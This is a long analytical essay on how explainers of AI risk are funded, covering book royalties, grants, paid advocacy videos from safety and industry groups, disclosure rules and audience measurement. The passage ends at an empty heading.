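Yudkowsky and Soares probably sold between 5,400 and 9,200 hardcovers in the United States in their book's first week, judging by the sales of titles ranked above and below it. The book was 13th among hardcover nonfiction titles on the Publishers Weekly list carried by WTOP. David McCullough's *History Matters* was ninth, and the following week's list, in Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025), implies that it had sold 9,217 copies by then. The book in 15th place had sold an average of about 5,400 copies a week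 over the previous two weeks, based on that list and an earlier Publishers Weekly list. A week later, Yudkowsky and Soares's book had dropped out of the top 25, in which the last title had sold 3,694 copies.

At the rates in the table, 9,200 hardcovers would earn about $31,000 in royalties, split between two authors, before any agent's fee. This leaves out e-books, audiobooks and foreign sales, and a book on this subject may do well in all three. But by this estimate, a New York Times bestseller can earn less in its best week than one person's annual salary.

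The total is much less certain. On a copy of Manifold's play-money forecasting market *How many copies of Yudkowsky and Soares' book will be sold*, traders gave a 78% chance that the book would sell between 20,000 and 99,999 copies worldwide in its first year. If half were hardcovers, royalties would be between $58,000 and $336,000. This is a weak guide, because the market had not resolved and traders with no money at stake have less reason to be careful.

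MIRI (2025) told donors that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than any income from it, and that sales would not bring in net income. It also repeated the authors' pre-release prediction that "we won't ever see a dime" unless the book did dramatically better than they expected. MIRI did not explain how the authors, their employer and any agent divided the advance. A reader, Avi Brach-Neufeld, had asked whether the proceeds would go to charity, because he thought people who ask others to buy a book for the good of humanity shouldn't profit from it. MIRI's account suggests there was no overall profit to give away, although it doesn't rule out some payment to the authors.

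MIRI could accept that loss because it wanted to change public opinion. The institute had about seven full-time communications staff, including the two authors, and spent about $7.1 million in 2025 on all its work. An independent author running the same campaign would have to pay for it out of the advance.

### Publishing without a publisher

Darren McKee self-published *Uncontrollable* through Amazon and introduced it in *Announcing New Beginner-friendly Book on AI Safety and Risk* (2023). He wanted to reach people with no science background, and thought no up-to-date book on AI safety was written for them. Before the book came out, he had advised another would-be author that getting a publisher usually requires an agent, who will usually want a one-page pitch.

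Self-publishing pays far more per copy than a publisher does. Amazon pays authors 70% of the price of most e-books that cost between $2.99 and $9.99, less a small delivery charge. A $9.99 e-book brings its author almost $7, nearly three times what a publisher would pay for a $13.99 one. At that rate, selling about 21,500 e-books would bring in $50,000 a year for three years, compared with 54,000 copies through a publisher. But self-published authors get no advance and have to pay for their own editing, cover and publicity.

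They may also find it hard to sell nearly that many. Soares had self-published *Replacing Guilt*, a book of advice on motivation. One Manifold trader guessed from its 253 Goodreads ratings that it had sold at most about 5,000 copies. If all had been $9.99 e-books, Soares would have made about $35,000 before costs.

McKee called the work "a hard journey" but did not publish his costs or sales. Audible's page for *Uncontrollable* describes it as a number one bestseller on Amazon's Canadian site. Amazon updates its rankings often and has many narrow categories, so a book can top one without selling many copies. Some buyers were also giving the book away. In *Giving away copies of Uncontrollable by Darren McKee*, Greg Colbourn (2023) offered to order free copies for anyone who sent him an address. McKee could earn royalties on these copies, but the money came from a supporter of the cause, much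 like a viewer's donation to a podcast.

Darren McKee doesn't seem to have depended on either kind of buyer. Qwoted's *Darren McKee*, a profile for journalists looking for experts, lists more than 15 years of work in government-style policy roles, as an analyst and senior advisor.

### A journalist's three years

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist with a newsletter, is closer to the independent creators who make videos and podcasts. His book *Obsolete* argues that AI companies are trying to replace human labour and that the public should stop them. In *"Sam Altman Would Hate It." My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, he apologised to his newsletter's readers for being away and wrote that the book had taken nearly three years and that he had worked on it for 12 hours almost every day. He told another audience, in *Help me launch Obsolete*, that it had been painful to sit out most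 of the public debate for six months while AI was changing so fast.

The book also came out later than planned. Library Supply, a New Zealand bookseller, listed it for November 2025. Lovely later announced a wide release for 23 June 2026, and Porchlight Books lists it for 29 September 2026. An author due the last instalment on publication would have waited ten months longer than the first date implied.

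Lovely's publisher, OR Books, is a small press that works with The Nation magazine and sells the paperback for $23. Publishers often pay authors about 7.5% of the list price on paperbacks, which would be $1.73 a copy. At that rate, Lovely would have to sell about 87,000 copies to make $50,000 for each of the three years, even with no agent taking a share. Small presses sometimes pay a larger share, and Lovely has not published his terms, advance or sales.

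He has been more open about his other support. In his newsletter, also called Obsolete, he discloses a grant from JueYan Zhang through the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and says the newsletter keeps full editorial independence. He was also a reporter in residence at the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, while he was writing the book. The pages describing this support don't give amounts, so readers can't tell how much of his income came from grants, journalism or the publisher.

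Lovely's launch had to rely more on volunteers than MIRI's did. He asked supporters to preorder, write reviews and introduce him to podcast hosts. Groups could get 20 to 40% off bulk orders, but he warned that such orders generally don't count towards bestseller rankings. An author who wants to make a bestseller list therefore has reason to prefer a hundred separate buyers to one organisation buying a hundred copies, even if both reach the same number of readers.

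### What else a book brings

A book gives journalists and podcast hosts a reason to invite its author. Yudkowsky and Soares appeared on *The Ezra Klein Show*, Sam Harris's *Making Sense* and other programmes, and MIRI says these appearances drew millions of views. Hank Green interviewed one of them on his personal channel without a sponsor, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, whereas ControlAI paid for its episode of SciShow. The attention also had a downside, since critics later accused people who warn about AI risk of inciting violence.

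Smaller books can also lead to invitations. McKee was a guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2023, 12 days after he announced *Uncontrollable*. The website for Lovely's *Obsolete* lists a Guardian opinion piece, a Vox interview and several video appearances from the months around the book's release. Lovely had already written for The Guardian and TIME before the book came out, so it can't account for all of these.

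These invitations earn an author money only if they lead to something that pays. A $3,000 talk would earn an author as much as the first 1,000 hardcovers. McKee advertises himself as a speaker, but his profile doesn't list his fees. New readers may also subscribe to an author's newsletter, though other people can recruit them too. For example, the Center for AI Safety, a separate nonprofit, has a page inviting readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to join its own mailing list.

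A successful book might also impress funders, but it doesn't guarantee that a fundraiser will meet its target. MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years shortly after the book came out, and members of Congress had told its staff that the book influenced their thinking. MIRI hoped to raise $4.4 million from donors, plus a $1.6 million matching grant. Despite a bestseller and millions of views, donors gave just over $1.8 million, which secured the whole grant but was only about 41% of the target for donations. They might have given less without the book.

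### Living from books alone

Most of the best-known authors on AI risk had another source of income. Lawfare places Yudkowsky and Soares in a line of writers that includes Nick Bostrom (*Superintelligence*, 2014), Max Tegmark (*Life 3.0*, 2017), Stuart Russell (*Human Compatible*, 2019) and McKee. Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell were all professors when they published these books. Yudkowsky and Soares work at MIRI, McKee had a career in policy, and Lovely worked as a journalist and had a grant.

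None of them is known to have lived on books alone. Some explainers may do so, because authors rarely publish their advances and a single large one can last for years. An advance of $150,000 would leave $42,500 a year for three years after the agent's commission. That is close to the $50,000 target, but the author would need another advance or another job by the fourth year.

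## Advocacy and industry groups that pay for messages

Few authors on AI risk live on books alone, and some creators may add to their income by making paid messages for advocacy or industry groups. A group that buys a message normally picks the subject and may read the script before anyone else does, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund let Rob Miles choose his own subjects. Groups on both sides of the dispute over AI regulation now offer this work. Known fees range from $100 for a short clip to a reported $5,000.

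### From the first approach to payment

Groups that pay for messages often have an agency find and approach creators with a particular audience. In April 2026 a marketing agency called SM4 offered lifestyle influencers on TikTok and Instagram $5,000 a video to talk about China and AI. Its client was Build American AI, a nonprofit that promotes the American AI industry. According to *The Influence Machine*, a Substack post that draws on reporting by WIRED, the agency wanted women who posted about family and lifestyle and had left-leaning followers.

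Groups worried about AI risk tend to approach science educators and people who already post about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer names the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, whose TikTok account, askcatgpt, offers tips on using AI.

A flat fee is the best deal for the creator. At $5,000 each, ten videos would bring in $50,000, while a YouTube channel with an RPM of $2.75 would need about 1.8 million views to earn $5,000 from ads. Explainable, a small agency that recruits creators for AI safety groups, pays by views instead. *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program* (Singh, 2025) set the rate at $100 for a video with 5,000 to 50,000 views, $200 for one with up to 100,000, and $400 above that, counted a week after posting. If half the videos fell in the lowest band and a fifth in the highest, as Singh expected, the average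 payment would be $190. At that average, a creator would need more than 260 videos a year to earn $50,000.

Other agencies pay creators for what viewers do after seeing a post. In 2023, Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company on the American right, promised creators a fee for each "conversion", which could be a click, a sign-up or a donation. Model Republic found these terms in an archived copy of the company's software and describes them in *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* Under such terms, a creator who posts often can still earn almost nothing if few viewers respond.

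The agency then sends a brief. Explainable's briefs turn a technical paper into talking points, visuals and possible openings, and creators decide how to present them. The agency checks each video for accuracy before it goes out. SM4's brief included sample scripts, one ending, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" A creator could presumably reword a sample script, but would find it hard to get paid for a video that reached a different conclusion.

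Some creators who are paid for a message name the payer on screen or aloud, some use only the platform's disclosure label, and some present the message as their own idea.

### ControlAI's partnerships

ControlAI, the British group that paid for Hank Green's SciShow episode, has built little audience of its own. The videos on its YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and the first months of 2026. The SciShow episode drew 1.8 million views and another paid collaboration on YouTube drew 1.6 million, together more than 400 times the channel's total. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public", and that people now get much of their information from creators.

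ControlAI's partnership with Rational Animations, the animation studio that also relies on foundation grants, shows most clearly how much influence ControlAI can have over a video. According to Rational Animations' *RA x ControlAI video*, studio writer Arthur Frost wrote the script with Miotti. They adapted it from The Compendium, an online text about extinction risk, and ControlAI gave several rounds of extensive feedback. The film follows a line on a chart from today's chatbots to "incomprehensible machine gods" and argues that humanity should stop or slow down until it knows how to control such systems.

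At the end, the narrator thanks ControlAI, says viewers can watch the film because of its support, and asks them to visit its website and join its campaign. The narrator does not say that ControlAI's founder helped write the film; only the written announcement mentions this. The narrator also says the subject has always been important to the channel. Rational Animations had indeed been making films about AI risk for years, so ControlAI had no need to change the studio's opinion. Its support more likely affected which text the studio adapted and what it asked viewers to do.

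None of these accounts gives ControlAI's fees, but estimates from CeSIA, a French group, offer a rough guide to what such work costs. In *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*, on Manifund, CeSIA forecast that a $36,000 programme with creators would cost about one cent a view, and estimated that sponsoring Kurzgesagt costs about four times as much per view. At those rates, 1.8 million views would cost between $18,000 and $72,000. The lower rate is a hopeful forecast that depends on a few videos doing far better than the rest.

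### Campaigns with many small creators

Unlike ControlAI, Explainable has spread its money over people with 10,000 to 100,000 followers. *What's going on in video in AI safety these days* (2025) lists campaigns Explainable ran to publicise papers by Apollo Research, ControlAI and the Center for AI Safety, the American nonprofit behind a well-known statement on extinction risk. By late 2025, ten creators had posted at least 15 videos, including one about whether AI models would choose Christians or atheists, and had drawn more than a million views in total.

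Akshyae Singh, who runs Explainable and was also leading the Frame Fellowship, argued that small creators have closer relationships with their followers and that a hundred different versions of a message would show which ones work. Singh asked donors for $55,000 to pay 100 creators for about 275 videos, an average of $550 per creator, which is a useful supplement but too little to live on. Six days before the fundraiser closed, it had raised nothing. Singh wrote in the same proposal that recruitment was slow because Explainable couldn't afford market rates.

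In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety also advertised for a social media manager, at $120,000 to $160,000 a year, to recruit creators and people who cut clips, and to build an "amplifier network". The salary is more than twice what Singh wanted for all 100 creators. Someone good at explaining AI risk might do better applying for that job than selling videos to the center.

The Future of Life Institute's campaign Protect What's Human looks for people whom viewers will recognise as ordinary Americans. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means roughly "Who is making us anxious about AI", describes a recruitment page run by the public relations firm People First. The firm wanted builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans, and set no minimum number of followers. Participants make a piece that follows a common framework, revise it, post it and are paid 10 to 15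 working days later. The article doesn't give the fee.

The institute announced the campaign in February 2026, with up to $8 million for its first phase. Most of the spending Huxiu describes is conventional advertising in five states, including $1.2 million for television, streaming and social media in North Carolina, although Huxiu presents the budget as money to pay ordinary people to front the campaign. The creators' share may be small. The campaign also quoted Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. She already held her views, having sued AI companies and testified to Congress about his death. Huxiu objects that the campaign's large budget gave her grief more political weight.

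### Build American AI and Urban Legend

Build American AI can spend much more, with about $50 million in cash in August 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). That would buy 10,000 videos at $5,000 each, but the group also had other plans. It planned to spend millions on a campaign supporting data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, through paid advertising, local organising and public education.

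Build American AI has ties to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) whose backers include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI told WIRED that the company itself had no organisational link to Leading the Future and had given it no money. Super PACs have to name their donors, but Build American AI, as a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, generally doesn't. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and "dark money" groups, its term for groups that spend on elections without revealing where their funds came from, before the 2026 midterms. The total covers opposing sides, since it includes money from Anthropic, which super PACs backed by its rivals accuse of wanting regulation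 for its own benefit.

The public knows about the $5,000 offers mainly through WIRED. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, Huxiu and *The Influence Machine* all repeat its reporting, so they don't independently confirm it. *The Influence Machine* emphasizes scripts about China taking American jobs, while Huxiu emphasizes creators' warnings that safety regulation would make the United States lose the race. *The Influence Machine* also reports that the funding was undisclosed, so to followers the posts would have looked like a lifestyle creator's personal worry about China.

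In November 2026 Model Republic reported on a larger and longer operation. Its investigator, Philip Dowdell, found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money over more than a year to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. He counted at least two dozen campaigns, each promoting a different link. The most common claims were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke", and that the Trump administration was right about China and AI chips, including Nvidia's sales there. Only three of the articles were cautious about AI. Most of the posts showed no sign of sponsorship, but one was labelled an ad and mentioned Build American AI.

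Dowdell identified the posts by following their links, which usually sent the reader through an address at mycreator.studio before opening the promoted article. That address recorded a code for the creator and the campaign. Several clues connect it to Urban Legend. Links from a web domain that WIRED had traced to the company in 2022 passed through it, and many of the destination pages had "urban_legend" in their addresses as the source of the visit. No other company appeared as a source on its own. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred such links also posted an invitation to sign up with Urban Legend and become "a paid influencer".

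This is strong evidence that the posts belonged to Urban Legend's campaigns, but weaker evidence that the influencers were paid. Dowdell had no invoices or contracts, the terms he found were three years old, and an influencer whose link nobody clicked might have earned nothing. Urban Legend declined to comment. The links also don't identify the clients. Several campaigns helped Nvidia, but someone else who wanted chip sales to China could have paid for them. The method misses anyone who received a flat fee and posted without a tracked link, so the count of 80 could be too low.

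Model Republic is a publication of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that scrutinises AI companies, so it has more reason to investigate the industry's influencers than ControlAI's. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, by one of its writers (Johnston, 2026), studied more than 10,000 tweets attacking people who warn about AI, and concluded that accounts tied to the industry and the White House had driven much of the attack. Johnston accepted that many well-funded groups are also trying hard to spread warnings about AI, and thought the charge of running a paid influence campaign applied to both sides.

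Companies can also court creators without paying for posts. OpenAI invited influencers to a luxury retreat in summer 2026, and critics faulted those who went for accepting hospitality from a company whose products might take creative jobs (IBTimes UK, *Influencers Criticised for Attending OpenAI Luxury Retreat Amid AI Job Threat Concerns*, 2026). Some attendees saw the retreat as a chance to learn how AI would affect their work.

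### The criticism of Hank Green

The SciShow episode *We've Lost Control of AI* came out in late 2025, and most of its critics objected to a specific omission rather than the sponsorship as a whole. Green left out the word "extinction" when he quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023, which begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The video's description also left the word out, although ControlAI used it three times on the page the description linked to.

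A blogger emphasized this omission in *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025). The blogger suggested that Green might have wanted to be kind to anxious viewers, or to worry them just enough to click through to ControlAI without asking hard questions, or that he might have been embarrassed.

ControlAI probably didn't ask for the cut. The script that Miotti helped write for Rational Animations quotes the same sentence with "extinction" in it, and the group's own page described the danger bluntly. Green or his writers more likely made the cut. Green doubts that AI would kill people, and that might well have led him to soften the sentence. Whoever made the change, it would give viewers a wrong idea of what the signatories had agreed to.

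The blogger also objected to Green's reliance on Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI, all of which want people to take the risk seriously. Green described the 2023 statement as "signed by Nobel Prize winners, scientists, and even AI company CEOs". He was right about the laureates, since Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis both signed it and won Nobel Prizes the next year. The blogger, following the YouTuber Carl Brown, claimed that the laureates had signed a different document, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which doesn't mention extinction. The Rational Animations script introduces the statement in almost the same words as Green. The two channels may have worked from the same ControlAI talking points, though the wording is also an obvious way to describe the list of signatures.

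Another critical video, *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*, disputed the episode's comparison of AI development with the Manhattan Project. It also checked claims about OpenAI's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and Anthropic's tests of whether AI could help with biological weapons. Its maker argued that talk of extinction distracts people from disinformation and from holding companies to account.

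When a technology reviewer stops discussing iPads to sell a screen protector, viewers can tell the review from the ad. The blogger thought SciShow had removed that distinction, because "the video itself is the advertisement". Brown, who said ControlAI had once approached him about working together, went further and compared the group to a propaganda arm of the AI industry. He and the blogger both thought licensing rules would protect the big companies from competitors who give their models away.

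That last charge is the weakest, because ControlAI asks governments to restrain the AI companies' central project, which would hurt those companies. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers without ties to the industry share the worry. It cites a 2024 survey in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10% or more. None of this shows who funds ControlAI, and the blogger found its funding opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticises the company, told the Inquirer that safety advocates aren't raising concerns in order to help the AI companies. But he also warned of "a real risk" that many people in the movement are too cozy with those companies and too reluctant to propose solutions that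 would hurt them much.

In his defense, Green told the Inquirer that he wanted viewers to understand a powerful technology by hearing a variety of views, all of which he takes seriously. He pointed to unsponsored interviews with Senator Bernie Sanders, Nate Soares and critics of AI hype. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that ControlAI had bought his opinion. It's a weaker defense of the episode, because those interviews are on his personal channel, where many SciShow viewers will never see them, and because it doesn't explain the missing word.

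### The offer to Sabine Hossenfelder

Sabine Hossenfelder, a German theoretical physicist who rates scientific claims on YouTube, turned down money to tell her audience that AI would kill them. She published a video about the offer on 5 September 2026. Two accounts that circulated in the following days disagree about who approached her.

According to Huxiu, the offer to Hossenfelder came from a lobbying firm that wouldn't name its client. The firm had already written the script, chosen the papers she would cite and decided how frightened she should look, and it left her little room to change anything. She also said that others pay creators to promote optimism about technology, and that most such deals stay hidden. In the blog post *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"* (4gravitons, 2026), a physicist writes that the approach "apparently" came from effective altruists who give grants for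 educational videos about AI risk.

Both accounts could be true, since a firm can act for a donor, but the offers they describe are very different. Under a grant for educational videos, Hossenfelder would write her own scripts, while the deal Huxiu describes would have paid her to perform someone else's. Huxiu's version is more detailed, but its author was arguing that money is used to manufacture fear of AI, and the harshest reading of the offer suited that argument. Neither account names an organisation or a sum, or includes a reply from whoever made the offer, so there isn't enough evidence to attribute it to ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute or any other known funder.

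### Educators and creators followed for their judgement

The physicist thought the offer was a mistake because of who Hossenfelder is, and that the same pitch would have been "totally reasonable" for other YouTubers. The argument starts from children's programmes on American public television, which are funded by government departments, foundations and companies that want children to know more about certain subjects. Nobody minds much, because the programme makers teach what is already known and viewers trust them to get it right. But a journalist who took money to reach a particular conclusion would be in trouble, because a journalist's job is to find the conclusion.

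Some science YouTubers, like the makers of children's television, can take an educational grant. Others, such as Hossenfelder, have followers who come for their judgments. She admits that viewers can't always tell which kind they are watching.

The distinction is useful, but it depends on the subject as much as on the person. A funder can safely pay for a programme about letters and numbers because nobody disputes them, and roughly the same is true of a programme about how engineers train a language model. But experts disagree about whether such a model's successors will wipe out humanity, so an educator who presents one answer has made a judgement, even if a sponsor supplied the words. SciShow is about as clearly educational as any channel on YouTube, and its critics still wanted to know why Green had trusted those sources.

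Viewers don't seem to make the distinction either. When Green admitted in August 2026 to using ChatGPT in preparing a script, many felt betrayed and began to doubt his earlier work, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). They objected partly because the words weren't his, so they may also object when a campaign group helps with a script.

Who controls the script matters more than what kind of creator reads it. If Hossenfelder was offered a grant with no script, she could have used the money to examine the case for AI doom and given that case a terrible rating. If Huxiu is right about the script and the facial expressions, the deal would have been bad for an educator too.

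Most independent explainers of AI risk are closer to Hossenfelder than to children's television. Liron Shapira's viewers come to hear him argue, and Zvi Mowshowitz's readers want to know what he makes of the week's news. Suppose an explainer with 500 subscribers paying $10 a month accepts $5,000 for a message and permanently loses 50 subscribers over it. Those 50 would have paid $6,000 a year, or about $5,000 after Substack's fees, so the lost income would cancel out the payment within a year and continue after that. A lifestyle creator risks much less because her followers never came for her views on China, which may help explain why SM4 went to such creators.

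### What creators have to disclose

In the United States, creators have clearer disclosure duties when they are paid to recommend a product than when they are paid to promote a policy message, such as a warning about China. The Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides require people who endorse a product to disclose any "material connection" with its seller, clearly and where viewers will notice it. Such connections include payment, free products and free trips. An influencer who recommends ChatGPT after attending OpenAI's retreat should therefore disclose the retreat. But the guides cover advertising, and a video on AI regulation usually doesn't advertise anything for sale. The commission also has little authority over genuine nonprofits, which include most of the groups that buy these messages.

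Election law doesn't fill the gap. Campaigns have to report what they spend, but the Federal Election Commission doesn't require influencers to tell followers that a campaign paid for a post. Its rules are even less likely to apply to a message about AI policy that mentions no candidate. Most of the posts that Model Republic found may therefore have been lawful even if every influencer was paid and didn't disclose it.

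British rules reach further in one respect, because the Advertising Standards Authority's code isn't limited to products. The authority treats a post as an ad if someone both paid for it and had some control over its content, and it expects the creator to label it plainly, usually with the word "Ad". The code would therefore probably cover a video that a British creator made for ControlAI with the group's edits. Ads whose main purpose is to influence voters in an election or referendum are exempt. British consumer law also bans hidden payments for promotion, whether or not the payer controlled the content, but it applies only to products.

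YouTube has its own rule, which applies wherever the creator lives. Anyone whose video contains a paid placement, sponsorship or endorsement must tick a box when uploading it, and YouTube then shows "Includes paid promotion" for the first few seconds. The label doesn't name the payer or show whether the payer bought a 60-second mention of accounting software or helped write the whole script.

It is less clear whether disclosure rules cover general grants. If a foundation pays a creator's salary for a year and never sees a script, the videos don't meet the British test for an ad, and American endorsement law doesn't apply unless the creator promotes something the foundation sells. YouTube counts a video as sponsored if a company financed all or part of it, so a grant for a particular series might require the label, but one that only covers living expenses probably wouldn't. The Future of Life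 Institute goes further than the law and requires disclosure from recipients of its media grants, of which it had made 30 by April 2026.

Some arrangements fall between a grant and a paid message. The first Frame fellows had to devote 60% of what they posted during the programme to AI's effects on society. Nobody dictated their conclusions, and the subject was broad enough that a fellow could post about office automation for eight weeks. But a follower who saw a creator switch from romance novels to AI that winter would have wanted to know about the requirement, and no law obliged the creator to disclose it.

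## How large the audience is and what it changes

Grantmakers, sponsors and advocacy groups pay explainers because people watch them. The most popular videos about AI risk have millions of views. Creators publish whichever audience figures they have, so some report subscribers, while others report views or watch hours.

| Channel or video | Audience | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Species | over 300,000 subscribers | April 2026 |
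| Lethal Intelligence | 162,000 subscribers | March 2026 |
| Siliconversations | 150,000 subscribers | June 2026 |
| Rob Miles's own channel | 773,000 watch hours in total | September 2025 |
| Doom Debates | over 20,000 watch hours a month on YouTube | September 2026 |
| Rational Animations' film with ControlAI | 1.4 million views | September 2025 |
| French video on which CeSIA advised | nearly 5 million views | late 2025 |
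| Frame's first 11 fellows | an estimated 7 million views | January to March 2026 |
| AI in Context, first video | 8.9 million views, 1.4 million watch hours | December 2025 |
| AI in Context, second video | 2.7 million views, 419,000 watch hours | December 2025 |

The Species figure comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer and the Siliconversations figure from *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. *Subscriber count graphs of popular YouTubers on ASI risk* (2026) lists Lethal Intelligence, Michael Zafiris's channel, and argues that a channel's growth matters more than its size. By that measure, Species is doing well. Its October 2025 video *What You Would See During an AI Takeover* had 2.4 million views when the channel had 224,000 subscribers, so the channel gained more than 75,000 subscribers in at most six months.

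Both AI in Context videos have continued to gain views. By May 2026, the first had more than 10 million and the second more than 3 million, according to 80,000 Hours. The first had nearly two million in its first week and 5.1 million by September 2025 (80,000 Hours, 2025). Few independents could match its launch, because the charity announced it in a newsletter to 500,000 people.

The French video may have the largest audience relative to its country. France has over 50 million adults, and the video has fewer views than a tenth of that number. Some of those views may also be repeats or come from Belgium, Switzerland or Quebec, so one supporter's estimate that more than a tenth of French adults had plausibly seen it is probably too high.

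Subscriber numbers can also mislead. During the Frame Fellowship, Mateus De Sousa went from 1,500 followers to just over 5,000, while his average video went from 20,000 views to 200,000. Most of his viewers must have been strangers the platforms had shown his videos to. Reaching strangers helps spread a message, but they are less likely to pay for a membership. De Sousa earned his living the following year from the Future of Life Institute and from the Seismic Foundation, which hired him for content strategy.

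### A few videos get most of the views

By December 2025, AI in Context's first video accounted for 77% of the combined views and watch hours of the channel's two videos. Even after the second came out, the first got more views on most days. In about five months, people watched the first video for nearly twice as long as they had watched everything on Miles's channel since it started. At its current rate, Doom Debates would need almost six years to match that watch time.

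Views also vary widely between videos on the same independent channel. Drew Spartz's retitled Species video has about 10 million views, roughly four times as many as his October one. The Future of Life Institute's channel had about 17 million views in 2025, about 12 million of them from three videos on autonomous weapons and nuclear war.

Income is just as uneven. Spartz said he made about $4 per thousand views on his shortest video (10 minutes) and $7 on his longest (40 minutes). At those rates, 10 million views would bring in $40,000 to $70,000 from ads, while 50,000 views would bring in $200 to $350. He added that sponsors usually pay five to ten times as much as ads, so a creator with one hit a year might live on it, though nobody can plan when a hit will come. Chana Messinger, who runs AI in Context, warned before the channel's second video that its audience would probably be much smaller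 than the first one's, and it was. Hank Green then urged his followers to watch the second video, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026), but the team saw no clear jump in its views.

Some of the largest audiences are on channels the explainer doesn't own. Miles estimated that people had spent 97 million minutes watching his AI videos on Computerphile, compared with 46 million on his own channel. The Computerphile videos accounted for about two-thirds of that viewing and spread the ideas, but they did not give him an advertising business.

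### Views that overstate attention

Podcast audiences are the hardest to count. By Trazzi's figures, an outsider who assumes that people watch a third of every episode will overstate a show's viewing almost threefold. YouTube figures also leave out people who listen in a podcast app. An estimate can therefore overstate a show's video audience and still understate its total audience.

Counting the wrong videos can cause even larger errors. In a September 2025 comparison of channels, Abramovitch listed the Future of Life Institute's podcast as having 17 million views, which was the total for the institute's whole channel. Trazzi added up the views on the podcast's own playlist and got about one million. Abramovitch said the institute hadn't answered his questions and that his figures for it were very uncertain.

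Creators can also buy views. Trazzi's test for this is the share of viewers who press "like". He gave the example of an episode with 20,000 views and 50 likes, or 0.25%, which he thought was 20 to 40 times too low for a video that people had found on their own. AI in Context's two videos had rates of about 4% and 6%, so his test seems reasonable, though a dull video could also have a low rate.

Bought views distort estimates of viewing time per dollar most when someone guesses the watch time. Suppose a podcaster buys 10,000 views of a two-hour episode at 3 cents each, the price Abramovitch gives for about 15 seconds of a viewer's attention. The podcaster gets 2,500 minutes of viewing for $300, or about eight minutes per dollar. An outsider who assumes that everyone watched 33% of the episode would estimate 396,000 minutes, or 1,320 per dollar.

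Abramovitch replied that creators' costs include what they spend on ads, and that ads work badly for videos that people don't also find on their own. His reply answers the complaint only for creators who sent him their real watch times, as The Cognitive Revolution did. Austin Chen, his co-author, thought that perhaps more creators should buy ads. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, doubted that people who hadn't chosen a video would be as valuable an audience. 80,000 Hours says it cut its spending on digital ads and YouTube sponsorships after an internal analysis of their impact.

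### Abramovitch and Chen's measure

Funders who want to compare a TikTok account with an animation studio need a common unit. Abramovitch took his inspiration from GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do per dollar, and proposed the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

score = (views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message) ÷ dollars

The first three terms give the viewer-minutes. Abramovitch wrote a program that collected the views and length of every video on a channel, then multiplied them by the share watched, using either 33% or the creator's own figure.

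Audience quality is a guess at how much a viewer's attention is worth. A person picked at random from the world counts as 1, and most audiences should fall between 1 and 10. He suggested that an audience of only the American president might be worth a billion. He gave every channel at least 2, because people who watch these videos have internet access, free time and some interest in the subject.

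Fidelity is how well a video conveys an important idea. The average Miles video scores 1. If a funder would swap four minutes of another video for one minute of an average Miles video, the other video scores 0.25. Nobody else scored above 0.5.

Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the funder wants viewers to believe. A funder who most wants people to change careers, and cares half as much about a pause in AI development, would score a video calling for a pause at 0.5. A video urging companies to build AI as fast as possible might get −1. The score therefore measures how much a video persuades viewers of what the funder wants them to believe, not how much they learn. An industry group using the same formula could get the reverse ranking.

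The dollars include the market value of unpaid work, and Abramovitch subtracted any money that a channel had earned from ads and sponsors.

Miles's channel shows how the calculation works and how easily it can change. Abramovitch started with 31.6 million minutes and a cost of $1 million. He gave Miles an audience quality of 12, and fidelity is 1 by definition. If alignment is also 1, the score is 31.6 × 12, or about 379. Miles then supplied corrections:

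| | Abramovitch's figures | Miles's minutes, original cost | Miles's minutes and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer-minutes | 31.6 million | 143.7 million | 143.7 million |
| Cost | $1 million | $1 million | $300,000 |
| Minutes per dollar | 32 | 144 | 479 |
| Score with a quality weight of 12 | 379 | 1,724 | 5,747 |

Part of the increase comes from better data. YouTube's records showed 46.4 million minutes on Miles's channel, so the program had missed almost a third of the viewing. The rest of the increase comes from Computerphile. Miles also offered a lower total of 121 million minutes, which excludes his earliest appearances there because he made them before he received any grants. Neither total comes with a figure for Computerphile's own production costs.

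The lower cost is harder to defend. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to cover income Miles had given up, as well as his grants. But some of the grant money paid for projects other than videos. The middle column is closest to the rule that Abramovitch applied to other creators, but the score can still change fifteenfold even if everyone accepts the quality weights.

### What a dollar buys

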